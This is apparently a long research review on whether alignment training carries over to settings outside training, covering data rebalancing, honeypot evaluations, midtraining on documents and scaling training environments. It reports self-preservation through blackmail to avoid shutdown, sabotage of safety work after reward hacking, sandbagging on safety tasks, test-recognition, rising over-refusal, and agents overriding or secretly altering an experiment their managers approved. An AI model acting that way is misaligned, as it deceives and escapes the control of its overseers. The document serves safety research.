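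Suppose two developers train models on a domain with 100 kinds of task, and each stops when the error rate on its own training mix is 5%. The first devotes 90% of training to ten kinds and spreads the rest evenly over the other 90. Its model could completely fail 45 of those 90 kinds, because together they make up only 5% of training. The second developer trains evenly on all 100 kinds, so its model could completely fail at most five. If deployment draws evenly on all 100 kinds, the first model could fail 45% of the time, compared with 5% for the second.

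Loukas and colleagues also bound the damage when deployment is uneven. They measure unevenness by entropy, which is highest for a uniform distribution. If r is the error rate on the uniform distribution and γ is the amount by which deployment's entropy falls short of the maximum, the error rate in deployment is at most

(γ + ln 2) / ln(1/r).

A deployment spread evenly over half the kinds of task has γ = ln 2. With r at 5%, the bound is 46% for every deployment at least that varied. For a firm that uses only one kind of task in a hundred, γ is ln 100 and the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The result therefore gives a much stronger guarantee to a developer with many varied customers than to any single customer with narrow needs.

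The theorem behind the uniform mix assumes that training can reach the same error rate on any distribution and that deployment stays within the domain. It does not account for what makes a particular kind of model extend some patterns and not others. It is also less relevant to a developer who has a sample of deployment data and can train on a distribution closer to that sample.

Developers rarely have uniform data, but they can rebalance what they have by giving each example a weight proportional to 1/p, where p estimates how common such examples are in training. Very large weights cause the same problem here as in reweighted tests, so Loukas and colleagues cap them. On photographs from wildlife cameras absent from training, their best version raised the score from 31.0 to 35.5 out of 100, with every species counted equally. On satellite-based estimates of wealth in unseen countries, basic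 rebalancing lowered the correlation with the true values from 0.78 to 0.75, and a tuned version only brought it back to 0.78. In a two-way classification of coloured digits, the best combination of rebalancing and light fine-tuning raised accuracy on the hardest group from 10% to 37%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. On some other datasets, the estimates of p were too inaccurate for rebalancing to help.

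To apply the method to the assistant, a developer must first decide what counts as one kind of task. A developer who divides coding into thirty kinds and treats email as one would give email 3% of an "even" mix. Using an even mix also doesn't identify the separating cases. If they make up 1% of a uniform distribution, the corner-seeking mouse still loses only 0.01 on average.

### Widening training beyond the expected uses

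Rebalancing can't supply a kind of task that training lacks. An informal proposal is to widen alignment training well beyond what the next product needs. The developer would vary what matters to a decision by adding high-stakes choices, such as whether to evade human control, what to do with an opportunity to take power, and how to reason about one's own goals. It would also vary details that should make no difference, including format, length, background details and how much room the model has to reason. Most training would stay on the expected uses, so the extra training could be modest.

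The proposal includes a map based on a neural network that learns to recognise forks. On the map, the training examples and their close neighbours form an island, and the gaps differ in how much of the island surrounds them.

| Place on the map | Forks | The email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Land | a familiar design from a familiar angle | a new chat question about databases |
| Lake | four tines, after training on three and five | a two-hour job, after training on shorter and longer ones |
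| Bay | six tines, after training on three to five | a familiar migration that lasts a week, after training on jobs of up to a day |
| Sea | two wooden tines, seen from below through a glass table against the light | running the whole firm for a year, after training in chat |

A network that has learned what makes something a fork should handle cases that fall in the gaps between its training examples. Errors are much more likely when a case is ordinary in most respects but beyond anything in training in one that matters. The developer can add examples to fill the gaps and widen the range, but for the edge cases it also has to decide what the right answer is. People might disagree about whether a thing with six tines is a fork, or about what an assistant should do when its instructions don't cover a situation.

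Varying the irrelevant dimensions of training data can keep a model from tying a behaviour to them. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* explains that a consistent pattern in the data, such as a fixed system prompt or a repeated phrase, can lead a model to learn a behaviour only when that pattern is present. If every example of caution in training is two paragraphs long, the assistant may be cautious only in short conversations. In robotics, randomly varying the wall textures, lighting and furniture in a simulator helped drones fly in real rooms. However, variation can also weaken the intended effect of training. The inoculation prompting post reports that rephrasing prompts often strongly hindered the suppression of unwanted traits.

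The most serious objection to mapping environments as points in a space is that nobody knows what the dimensions are. Simple features can be counted, but there is no agreed way to measure how far one conversation is from another. The probability a model assigns to a text could serve as a measure, but this is close to circular, because it defines unfamiliar inputs by the model's own response to them. A two-dimensional map is also misleading because the real space has many more dimensions. Doubling the range of each of twenty independent features multiplies the volume of the space by 2²⁰, or about a million, so a fixed number of examples becomes a million times sparser. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random step from a gap in the training data almost never leads back to the region the data covers.

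Defenders of the proposal reply that language models evidently represent abstract properties such as honesty, and that training could act on those representations directly. But a model may also represent "honesty when someone can check", and examples in which someone always checks could reinforce either property. Whether the extra training strengthens the broad property or the narrow one depends on details that nobody can yet predict.

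Another objection is that the added scenarios will look strange. An assistant that usually handles customer records has good reason to suspect a test if it finds an unguarded chance to seize control of a data centre. Training on such scenarios may then improve its behaviour only in tests, as happened when Kutasov and colleagues trained on test-like scenarios. A model that mistook every strange situation for a test might behave well in real emergencies too, but it would be unwise to rely on this. Widening the range of scenarios could also backfire if the rest of training teaches conflicting behaviour. A system that has learned to acquire resources from thousands of tasks, and to call itself a harmless helper from only a few, might on reflection give little weight to what those few taught it. Little research has tested the proposal directly on alignment so far.

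### Learning which tasks belong to training

*Whack a mole generalisation resistance could be facilitated*, a blog post that began as an internal research memo, separates ordinary failures such as overfitting from "active" ones, in which some process inside the model makes its behaviour worse. The active failure it describes could grow out of a useful ability to recognise different kinds of training task. Training tasks differ in what they reward. For example, tampering with an automatic check raises the score when that check alone decides it, but not when a person also reads the work. A model that can tell which kind of task it has will collect more reward, so training may strengthen its picture of what training tasks look like. The post calls this training-distribution imprintation. A model could also acquire the picture from documents about how companies train their systems.

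Suppose the assistant has such a picture and follows the rule "if this resembles a training task, do what earns reward there; otherwise, follow your own tendencies". The developer finds that it handles email badly and adds email tasks to training. This could change the assistant's tendencies, as the developer wants, or it could merely teach the assistant that email resembles a training task. Email scores rise in both cases, but in the second the assistant will behave just as badly in the next setting that training doesn't cover, and the developer will have to add tasks for that setting too.

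The post's author considers this entirely plausible but is unsure how likely it is to arise naturally, and calls for experiments. The planted-policy models of Barzdukas and colleagues came from the author's own team. The simplest of them mixes two policies named Alice and Bob. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. At first, the model took each name about half the time. After reinforcement learning on A questions alone, it always took the name Alice. Its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, while its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero. Training on B had the opposite effect. The same happened when the researchers replaced the labelled questions with reading comprehension questions and science questions.

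Barzdukas and colleagues also analyse an idealised model in which training can't alter the policies at all and only changes their weights. Each policy has a score η that determines its weight w, and the score changes at the rate

w × (r − R),

where r is the policy's average reward on the training tasks and R is the average for the whole mixture. Behaviour outside training appears nowhere in this expression. Policies with less than the highest reward die out. If several tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight keeps extending its lead over the others. In this idealised model, an assistant with equally rewarded rules for protecting data and for pleasing readers would drift further towards whichever it leaned to before the training began.

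These results are still existence proofs with planted policies, mostly in a one-billion-parameter model, and they don't show an internal list of training tasks growing longer. Planted misbehaviour is also often fragile, and other researchers have seen it vanish after unrelated training. Barzdukas and colleagues would like more natural demonstrations and point to a 2026 paper by Xiao and Phuong as a start.

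The author is particularly concerned that a model might do poor work on AI safety research while doing well on the tasks in its training. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, OpenAI has disclosed that its Astra model consistently does worse on safety tasks than on capabilities tasks. Such a gap could have many causes, and the disclosure alone doesn't show which one is responsible.

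### Training on recent deployment

The main reply to the worry is to keep training close to deployment. In online training, the developer regularly updates the model on its most recent real tasks. A fixed training set can't keep up in this way because, as *Breaking down the training deployment dichotomy* notes, deployment may change over time in ways nobody can foresee. If the firm's email work enters training within a week, the assistant has far less opportunity to treat email as work that training doesn't cover.

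However, some delay always remains, and tasks often contain clues to their date. In the year-label experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, each round of training would have looked successful even though accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero. The model chose the policy with a 2025 cut-off 81% of the time after the round on 2025, and the one with a 2026 cut-off 96% of the time after the round on 2026. The researchers suggest removing dates and similar clues from prompts where possible. More frequent updates would also shorten the delay, but may be too expensive.

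Online training needs a score for every task as well, and real tasks don't come with one. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One example is deciding how much a set of related safety results proves when they all share the same assumptions. If people approve of mistaken answers, training on their approval teaches the model to produce the mistakes they are least likely to catch, and fresh data doesn't help. The remaining options are to improve the supervision, perhaps by splitting the task into parts that people can judge, or to train on easier tasks and rely on generalisation to the harder ones.

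Repeated updates can also weaken a model's safety training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that this training resides in the same parameters that every update changes. An assistant that learns from a month of rushed migrations might lose some of its caution, and tests run before the update would not reveal the loss, so the model needs to be tested again after each update. Many customers will also refuse to share their data, so the most sensitive deployments may contribute the least to training.

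Even with perfect scores and willing customers, recent traffic contains few examples of rare events. If one session in 10,000 gives the assistant a tempting reason to delete the only backup, a batch of 50,000 sessions will contain about five. If the assistant fails all five, the average return falls by 0.0001, a hundredth of what the corner-seeking mouse lost, and the backups are gone before the developer can train on those sessions. So the developer has to construct extra examples of such cases in advance, as it does for testing, and still needs a way to generate and score them.

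## Experiments: alignment training that does and does not reach new settings

Researchers at Anthropic have tried several ways of constructing such examples and measured which ones improve a model's conduct in settings left out of training. They started from a failure described in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025). In a simulation where all the people and companies were fictional, Claude Opus 4 was handling a company's email when it learned that it would soon be shut down and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. In as many as 96% of runs, it resorted to blackmail, threatening to reveal the affair unless he called off the shutdown.

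### Why chat training left a gap

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. First, the rewards in Claude's safety training might have accidentally encouraged such behaviour. Second, the behaviour might have spread from training on coding and other skills. Third, the safety training might not have covered situations like this one, so the model fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, where science fiction often features an AI threatened with shutdown. They concluded that this gap in the safety training was largely responsible. Claude 4's chat-based safety training had been enough for models that people mostly used in chat, but not for agents with tools.

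The evidence for this diagnosis is indirect but fairly consistent. When the researchers gave a smaller model a scaled-down version of the safety training, misconduct fell slightly and then levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The safety training had apparently tied good conduct to a character called Claude, which the model partly dropped when the prompt read like the opening of a thriller. Improvements from better training data also persisted through later reinforcement learning, which would be surprising if the rewards were causing the misconduct.

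Two studies from October 2026 found a similar gap between chat and tool use. *Behavior Beyond Text* put 2,304 prompts to five models and found that a model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to its safety with tools. The gap reached as much as 66% of the requests that the model had refused in chat. The internal signal behind chat refusals was weaker during tool use in four of the five models, but restoring it prevented only a minority of the unsafe tool calls in four of the five. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, about a third of the harmful tool calls came with a written refusal in the same turn.

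Chat training can still affect tool use. *Before Retrieval Begins* also includes a pilot, with one run per model, in which training on written refusals alone lowered the rate of harmful tool calls by 20 to 62 percentage points in three models. A fourth model also made fewer harmful calls, but it stopped making some harmless ones too.

### Practising on the test

Kutasov and colleagues measured progress mainly with three honeypot evaluations, tests that offer the model a tempting chance to misbehave, in this case by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They used an automated assessment of a broader range of misconduct as a held-out check.

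The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of the right behaviour in situations very like the tests. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it. They then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens (word fragments), in which the assistant had declined the unethical option. Average misbehaviour on the honeypots fell only from 22% to 15%.

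The researchers then improved the reasoning in the responses by adding instructions when generating them, such as to be open about uncertainty and to leave final decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training the model on the responses. In one of the original responses, an assistant that assesses ship repairs refuses to sabotage a rival system, but mostly discusses its own goals. In a response generated with the added instructions, the assistant also refuses, but it considers the rule against falsifying records, agrees that the staff have a fair complaint, and plans to raise it through proper channels. Training on the second kind of response reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

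| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, ordinary refusals | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, better reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More test-like scenarios, better reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows have the same honeypot score, but the one trained on advice did better on the broader assessment. A developer who looked only at the honeypots would have judged them equally safe, even though one model's score partly reflected training on similar scenarios.

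This has also happened with released models. Kutasov and colleagues report that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios like the test, so Haiku 4.5's perfect score is much weaker evidence of good behavior in other situations than Opus 4.5's. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is less controlled than the one in the table.

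Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct practice sensible for a narrow fault, such as susceptibility to one trick that gets around a model's safeguards. They object to it when the test is a proxy for a much wider failure, as the blackmail test is.

### Giving advice instead of facing the temptation

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant helps them think it through. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to choose a number, asks what caused an earlier blackout, and suggests automating only the reversible, low-impact measures. Nothing threatens the assistant, and it has nothing to sabotage. Training on 3 million tokens of such conversations still worked as well on the honeypots as training on 85 million tokens of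 scenarios that resembled the honeypots.

To produce this data, Claude drafted a dilemma, revised it to sound more like a real user, answered it, and rewrote the answer using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave. The researchers then left out individual steps to see which ones mattered. Misbehaviour rose to 2% when Claude didn't revise the dilemmas, an increase within the margin of error, and to 19% when it didn't rewrite the answers.

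That is almost as high as the 22% without any added training, so conversations about ethical dilemmas did very little on their own. Most of the benefit came from the quality of the answers. A developer with a small budget may do better to improve a few thousand answers than to generate many more scenarios, if it can reliably recognise a good answer. Anthropic's existing scoring model was not reliable enough. When the researchers used it to select responses to the test-like scenarios, the results were worse than with a simple filter for refusals.

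Kutasov and colleagues think the data worked because it taught the model why some actions are better than others. A small experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, gives this idea some support. They trained a small open model on mathematics problems with the final answer in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. It boxed 10.3% of its answers. When each training response also stated that the model always boxes its final answer, it boxed 94.5%. But when the added sentence instead said only that the question belonged to a larger set of problems, it still boxed 62.5%, and de la Fuente and Conmy can't explain why. Some of the benefit that researchers attribute to giving reasons may therefore come from other changes in the text.

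The tests with richer behaviours fit the original idea better. A model trained on advice that explicitly considered animal suffering showed more concern for animals in new situations than one trained on similar recommendations justified by ordinary practical reasons. The first model also answered coding questions normally, without mentioning animals.

### Documents, stories and unused tools

If a model follows the patterns in its original training text in situations that safety training doesn't cover, changing that text might help. Kutasov and colleagues generated blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts that discussed Claude's constitution, along with stories about AI characters who behave well. The stories often described a character's reasoning and emotions, and many involved situations no more dramatic than a difficult conversation with a user. They did not target blackmail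 or the other honeypots. Training on a large collection that emphasized these stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

A rate of 19% is still high, but the result is good evidence of generalisation because the documents are so unlike the test. Blackmail kept falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens, the largest size tested. The training also risked teaching the model to recite the constitution without acting on it. Models that knew its content better blackmailed less often, but even Opus 4.5 still answered differently when asked about "Claude's" beliefs than when asked about "your" beliefs.

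To see whether the gains would last, the researchers further trained several versions of a small model with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions that began with better conduct kept their lead. Since this later training also rewarded good conduct, the experiment doesn't show what would happen after long training on mathematics or code alone.

The simplest change was to the chat environments, most of which contained little besides a harmful request from a user. The researchers kept the request but added tool descriptions and longer, more varied background instructions. The tools were never useful for the task, and a user was always present. Even so, scores on the honeypots improved faster when the training mix included the modified environments, though the effect was small but statistically significant.

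This is the most direct test of the diagnosis, because it adds tools to safety training without showing the model any example of a temptation at work. In coverage-driven verification terms, it varies two dimensions that had been nearly constant. The researchers changed both together, though, so we can't tell from the result how much the tool descriptions contributed. The email assistant's developer could easily make the same change to its chat training, but it would be unwise to expect this to make up for the lack of real email tasks.

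### OpenAI's contrary result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports much less encouraging results for training on documents. Midtraining is a stage between the original training on text and the later training on conversations and tasks. OpenAI used documents from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which had reported striking success with them.

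Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. They tested the models with 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. When about 1% of the training text described AI systems behaving well in such situations, misaligned answers fell from 45% to 9% on questions that had matching documents, and from 40% to 6% on questions from a textbook that had none. After identical training on conversations, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, models trained with the extra documents gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for models trained without them.

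For its own experiment, OpenAI made three versions of a model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on 230,000 about badly behaved AI, and the third on neither set. OpenAI then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents.

On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three versions ranked as expected, although the differences were smaller than in the original study. That ranking did not hold on more realistic tests. The versions trained on documents about good AI and bad AI scored about the same on five of the seven chat evaluations, and the bad-AI version did better on a benchmark of concern for people's well-being. On every chat test, both versions scored at least as well as the one trained without the documents, so OpenAI suggested that the documents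 may help by making alignment a more prominent topic, regardless of how the AI in them behaves.

The agent tests covered secret rule-breaking, as well as coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. The version with the good examples did best on some of these tests and worst on another. The three versions' average results across all the agent tests did not differ significantly.

### What could explain the disagreement

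The studies by OpenAI and Anthropic are hard to compare directly, because they differ in almost every part of the design.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI | Kutasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | similar to o4-mini | mostly the base models of Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 |
| Documents | AI systems choosing well or badly in set scenarios | the same collection | the constitution, Claude's character and varied stories |
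| Amount | about 5.5 billion tokens | about 340 million | up to about 350 million |
| Later training | conversations and preferences, some about safety | mathematics, coding and reasoning | general conversations, then harmlessness in one experiment |
| Tests | two-option questions | two-option questions, chat and agent tasks | honeypots, questions about the constitution, automated assessment |

The amount of text can't explain the difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's results, because their largest collections were almost the same size. It might explain why OpenAI's effects were smaller than those of Tice and colleagues, who used about sixteen times as much text.

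Differences between the tests explain part of the disagreement. Choosing the better of two written options is much easier than noticing a dilemma halfway through a task, so the questions from Tice and colleagues may overstate how far the documents' influence extends. OpenAI and Anthropic both tested a blackmail scenario, and their results partly agree. OpenAI's model did better on a version of it after training on documents about well-behaved AI than after training on documents about badly behaved AI. With that test alone, OpenAI's study would have looked like a success. But Anthropic's documents also improved scores on a light version of its broader assessment, so the choice of tests is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

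The content of the documents may matter too. Anthropic's material describes the character that the model will later play, while the documents from Tice and colleagues show various fictional AI systems making particular choices. A model could learn that an AI monitor in a story is honest without taking this as information about itself. The experiment with names makes this explanation somewhat plausible, though nobody has tested it by training the same model on both collections.

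The later training seems to be the most important difference. If documents mainly change what a model learns from later examples of good conduct, they should have little effect in an experiment without such examples. OpenAI's experiment shows that these documents don't replace safety training, but it did not test whether they would make that training generalise better.

### Teaching the principles before the examples

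In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested combining two kinds of training on open models. They first trained a model on synthetic documents that discuss its model spec, a document that sets out how the model should behave, and then on examples of behavior that follows the spec.

A toy experiment shows how the documents can settle an ambiguity in the examples. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a small Llama model on identical conversations in which the assistant states its cheese preferences, for example cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things or for American ones. One copy had first been trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values. On subjects such as art and transport, the first copy favoured cheaper items. The second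 took more pro-American positions on political questions. The cheese conversations alone left open which value the model would learn, just as chat left open whether the email assistant had learned to protect data or to please readers.

The more realistic experiment used two 32-billion-parameter models. The spec explained, among other things, why a fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The training examples were single chat exchanges. In the test, each model worked as a company's email agent, encountered information that it might be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee.

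| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the added training | 68% | 54% |
| Chat examples with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then chat examples | 5% | 7% |

Neither documents nor examples alone came close to this result, which supports the idea that OpenAI's design removed the stage in which documents have most of their effect. Without the documents, the researchers needed between 10 and 60 times as many examples to match the combination, depending on the model and the kind of example. However, with enough examples containing written-out reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached almost zero misconduct with or without the documents. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage of midtraining might therefore disappear after extensive reasoning training, which OpenAI's models received.

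They also compared specs that extended the same five rules with either explanations of the values behind them or a longer list of more detailed rules. Both additions reduced misconduct, but the explanations did more to stop models from citing their own safety rules to justify harmful actions. In Qwen2.5-32B, the share of such reasoning fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules.

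De la Fuente and Conmy examined the released Qwen3-32B models and found that the training had lowered their scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, which the original study had not measured. The drop apparently occurred because Claude had written the example responses in a style unlike Qwen's. Mixing in Qwen's own ordinary answers from the start of training prevented most of the drop while keeping misconduct low.

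The second problem is that further training on harmless, unrelated examples weakened the good conduct. For a developer who keeps updating a model, this is more serious than the first problem. At the worst point, the model trained on examples alone had lost 88% of its improvement, compared with 39% for the model also trained on the documents. Each figure comes from one training run, so the exact values are uncertain, but the difference is large.

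### Rewarding good traits in ordinary conversations

Training a model on a narrow kind of misconduct can also make it behave badly in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) trained models in environments where cheating could earn the reward. The models began to attempt sabotage of safety work at about the time they learned to cheat, according to *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026).

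Jagadeesh and colleagues, at OpenAI, asked whether good conduct spreads in the same way. They defined fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and generated difficult conversations involving them in twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a director wants a cosmetic software update on 620 warehouse robots within the hour, while most of them are busy. A good answer offers a workaround or a small, reversible trial. The researchers replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mix with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one trained on only the standard mix, using the same amount of computation.

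The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 alignment and health evaluations outside the training set. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. One improvement was on an evaluation of deceptive tool use, although the added training had not targeted how the model uses tools.

A stricter test trained a model only on conversations about health. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, 14 of them significantly. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, even though health conversations contain no practice in resisting the temptation to rig a software test. That score still leaves plenty of room for improvement.

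To check whether the conversations themselves were responsible, the researchers also kept the same 5% of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the traits. This produced no significant gains on ten representative evaluations, while rewarding the traits had produced seven. The advice experiment at Anthropic had a very similar outcome. When the subject matter stayed the same but the answers were less good, most of the benefit disappeared. Developers choosing training environments therefore need to know what each one teaches the model to do, as well as which situations it covers.

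Along with the improvement, the refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. Refusing is often right in a test about harmful conduct, but it doesn't help a user with an ordinary request. When Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only questions that both models answered, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, so refusals don't explain the whole improvement.

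They also tested whether the gains would persist under harmful instructions and fine-tuning. Instructions to act as a careless medical adviser lowered the ordinary model's average score on health and mental health tests by 0.25, compared with 0.12 for the model with the added training. That model also held up better after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but the comparison model in that experiment had received no reinforcement learning, so some of the protection might have come from extensive reinforcement learning of any kind.

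### What the test suites leave open

Given the results from Anthropic and OpenAI, developers can reasonably expect some transfer from chat to agent work, but they can't predict how a model will behave in a particular new setting. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the rankings of OpenAI's models across a large collection of alignment tests. The average correlation between two tests was only 0.107, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is more than chance would produce, and the researchers regard it as a sign of shared underlying tendencies, but it is far too weak for a developer to infer a model's rank on one test from its rank on another.

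New scenarios also still reveal misconduct in models that pass the old ones. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed agents in a fictional AI laboratory whose managers had overruled the agents' objections to an experiment. Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in the earlier honeypots, blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, partly by trying them on these two models, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use or about which company's models are safest. They do show that a model can have a perfect score on blackmail tests and still often act without permission in other scenarios.

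Twenty runs are also too few to show that failures are rare. If none of the 20 fails, the failure rate in that scenario could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

Kutasov and colleagues accept that their tests can't rule out harmful autonomous action in situations they didn't try, and they don't claim that their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. The improvement in released Claude models is hard to attribute to any one method, since Anthropic changed rewards, environments and data over the same period. Outside researchers can repeat the work on open models, as de la Fuente and Conmy did, but they can't repeat the training of Claude or OpenAI's models. Both companies also built their own training data and many of their own tests, so the same mistaken idea of good conduct could shape both the data and the tests, and the model would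 still score well.

A better score could also mean that the model has become better at recognising tests. OpenAI names this as a possible side effect of midtraining but did not measure it. Jagadeesh and colleagues addressed this possibility with 16 evaluations based on real user data, and their model improved on 14 of them. The average gain on the 16 was 3.6 percentage points, well below the 9.1 points for the full set of 53 evaluations. Real conversations may offer less room for improvement, or the model may behave better when a prompt looks artificial, and the averages are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

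## Experiments: adding more and more varied training environments

A person or a scoring model has to judge whether an assistant behaved well, and both make mistakes. But a simple program can check whether an agent finished a game level or solved a Sudoku. Researchers who study competence can therefore measure how the number of training environments affects performance in new ones much more precisely than those who study behavior.

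In the late 2010s, researchers ran these experiments with video games whose levels a program generates at random. In one such game, CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained agents on different numbers of CoinRun levels and gave each agent 256 million time steps of training.

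| Training levels | Success on those levels | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

The agent that does worst on new levels scores highest on its training levels, so training scores don't reveal the problem. The number of levels needed also depends on the game and the network. A simpler network scored only 87.6% on new CoinRun levels after training on 16,000 levels, and in randomly generated mazes the gap between scores on training and new levels closed only at about 128,000 training levels.

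*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to the 16 games of the Procgen benchmark and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to generalise. The researchers also trained agents on levels in a fixed order. These agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the order was shuffled, they turned out to have learned almost nothing general. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) still reports significant gaps between training and test performance in all 16 games for PPO, a standard training algorithm. The gaps are partly by design, because the usual protocol allows only 200 or 500 training levels, near the point where generalisation begins.

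*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "environment scaling" to mean three things: collecting more attempts at the same tasks, adding tasks under the same rules, and building new worlds with different rules. The game experiments add tasks under the same rules, since a new CoinRun level keeps the rules of CoinRun. When a firm gives the email assistant a shell and an inbox, the rules change too, so the game results may be of little help in estimating how many environments the assistant's developer needs.

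### From one kind of puzzle to 256

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) varied the rules by building 400 environments for language models, each with its own kind of problem. In each environment, one program generates the problems and another checks the answers. For Sudoku, the generator blanks out cells in a completed grid, and the checker only has to apply the rules. For integration, the generator creates a function, differentiates it and gives the model the derivative to integrate.

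Each environment adjusts its difficulty to the model. It begins with its easiest problems and adds a harder level once the model answers at least 90% of the current hardest ones correctly, keeping at most four levels in use by dropping the easiest. With this training method, a model learns only from problems it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and these eventually ran out when the researchers trained a model on sorting short lists. No single difficulty setting suits every environment. After 400 steps of training on 256 environments together, the hardest level in use ranged from 0 to 12 across environments, and models trained on a fixed range of 0 to 20 did consistently worse.

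To measure the effect of adding environments, Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 of the 400 for testing and drew 50 problems from each. They trained each of four models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the others, with the same training setup each time. The single environment was multiplication. The set of four added division, sorting and a number game, and each larger set contained all the smaller ones. Every increase improved accuracy on the 2,500 held-out problems for all four models. The researchers show the accuracies as curves and don't state the size of the gain. They point out that multiplication alone could supply unlimited problems, so the improvement can't come simply from having more data.

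*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes this as a scaling law and argues that diversity determines whether adding environments helps. Four set sizes are weak evidence for a law, and the experiment can't isolate the effect of diversity, because the larger sets contain both more environments and more kinds of them. The larger sets are also more likely to contain environments similar to the held-out test environments. Those include a minimum spanning tree problem and a skyscraper puzzle, and the set of 256 has variants of both. If a held-out puzzle closely resembles one of the other 350 environments, a random set of 16 has about a 5% chance of including that environment, and a random set of 256 has a 73% chance.

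Another result from Zeng and colleagues is less open to this objection. They took a model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning and trained it on all 400 environments. Its average score on six outside benchmarks of mathematics, coding and logic rose by 3.37 percentage points in about 1,100 GPU hours. Continuing the original training for 3,600 GPU hours added only 0.49 points. Training on the new environments clearly helped on outside tasks, but the two runs also differed in the type of problem and the way difficulty was set, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of environments.

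Agents that use tools show a similar trend. *Agent-World* (2026) describes 1,978 environments, each with a database and working tools, that AI agents built from web data. The paper reports that the trained agents' average score on parts of three tool-use benchmarks rose clearly with the number of these environments.

### Agents in five environments

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined transfer between a few very different environments. WebShop is a simulated online shop, SearchQA consists of questions that require a search engine, and TextCraft involves crafting items from Minecraft. In AlfWorld the agent does household tasks described in text, and in BabyAI it moves around a grid. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

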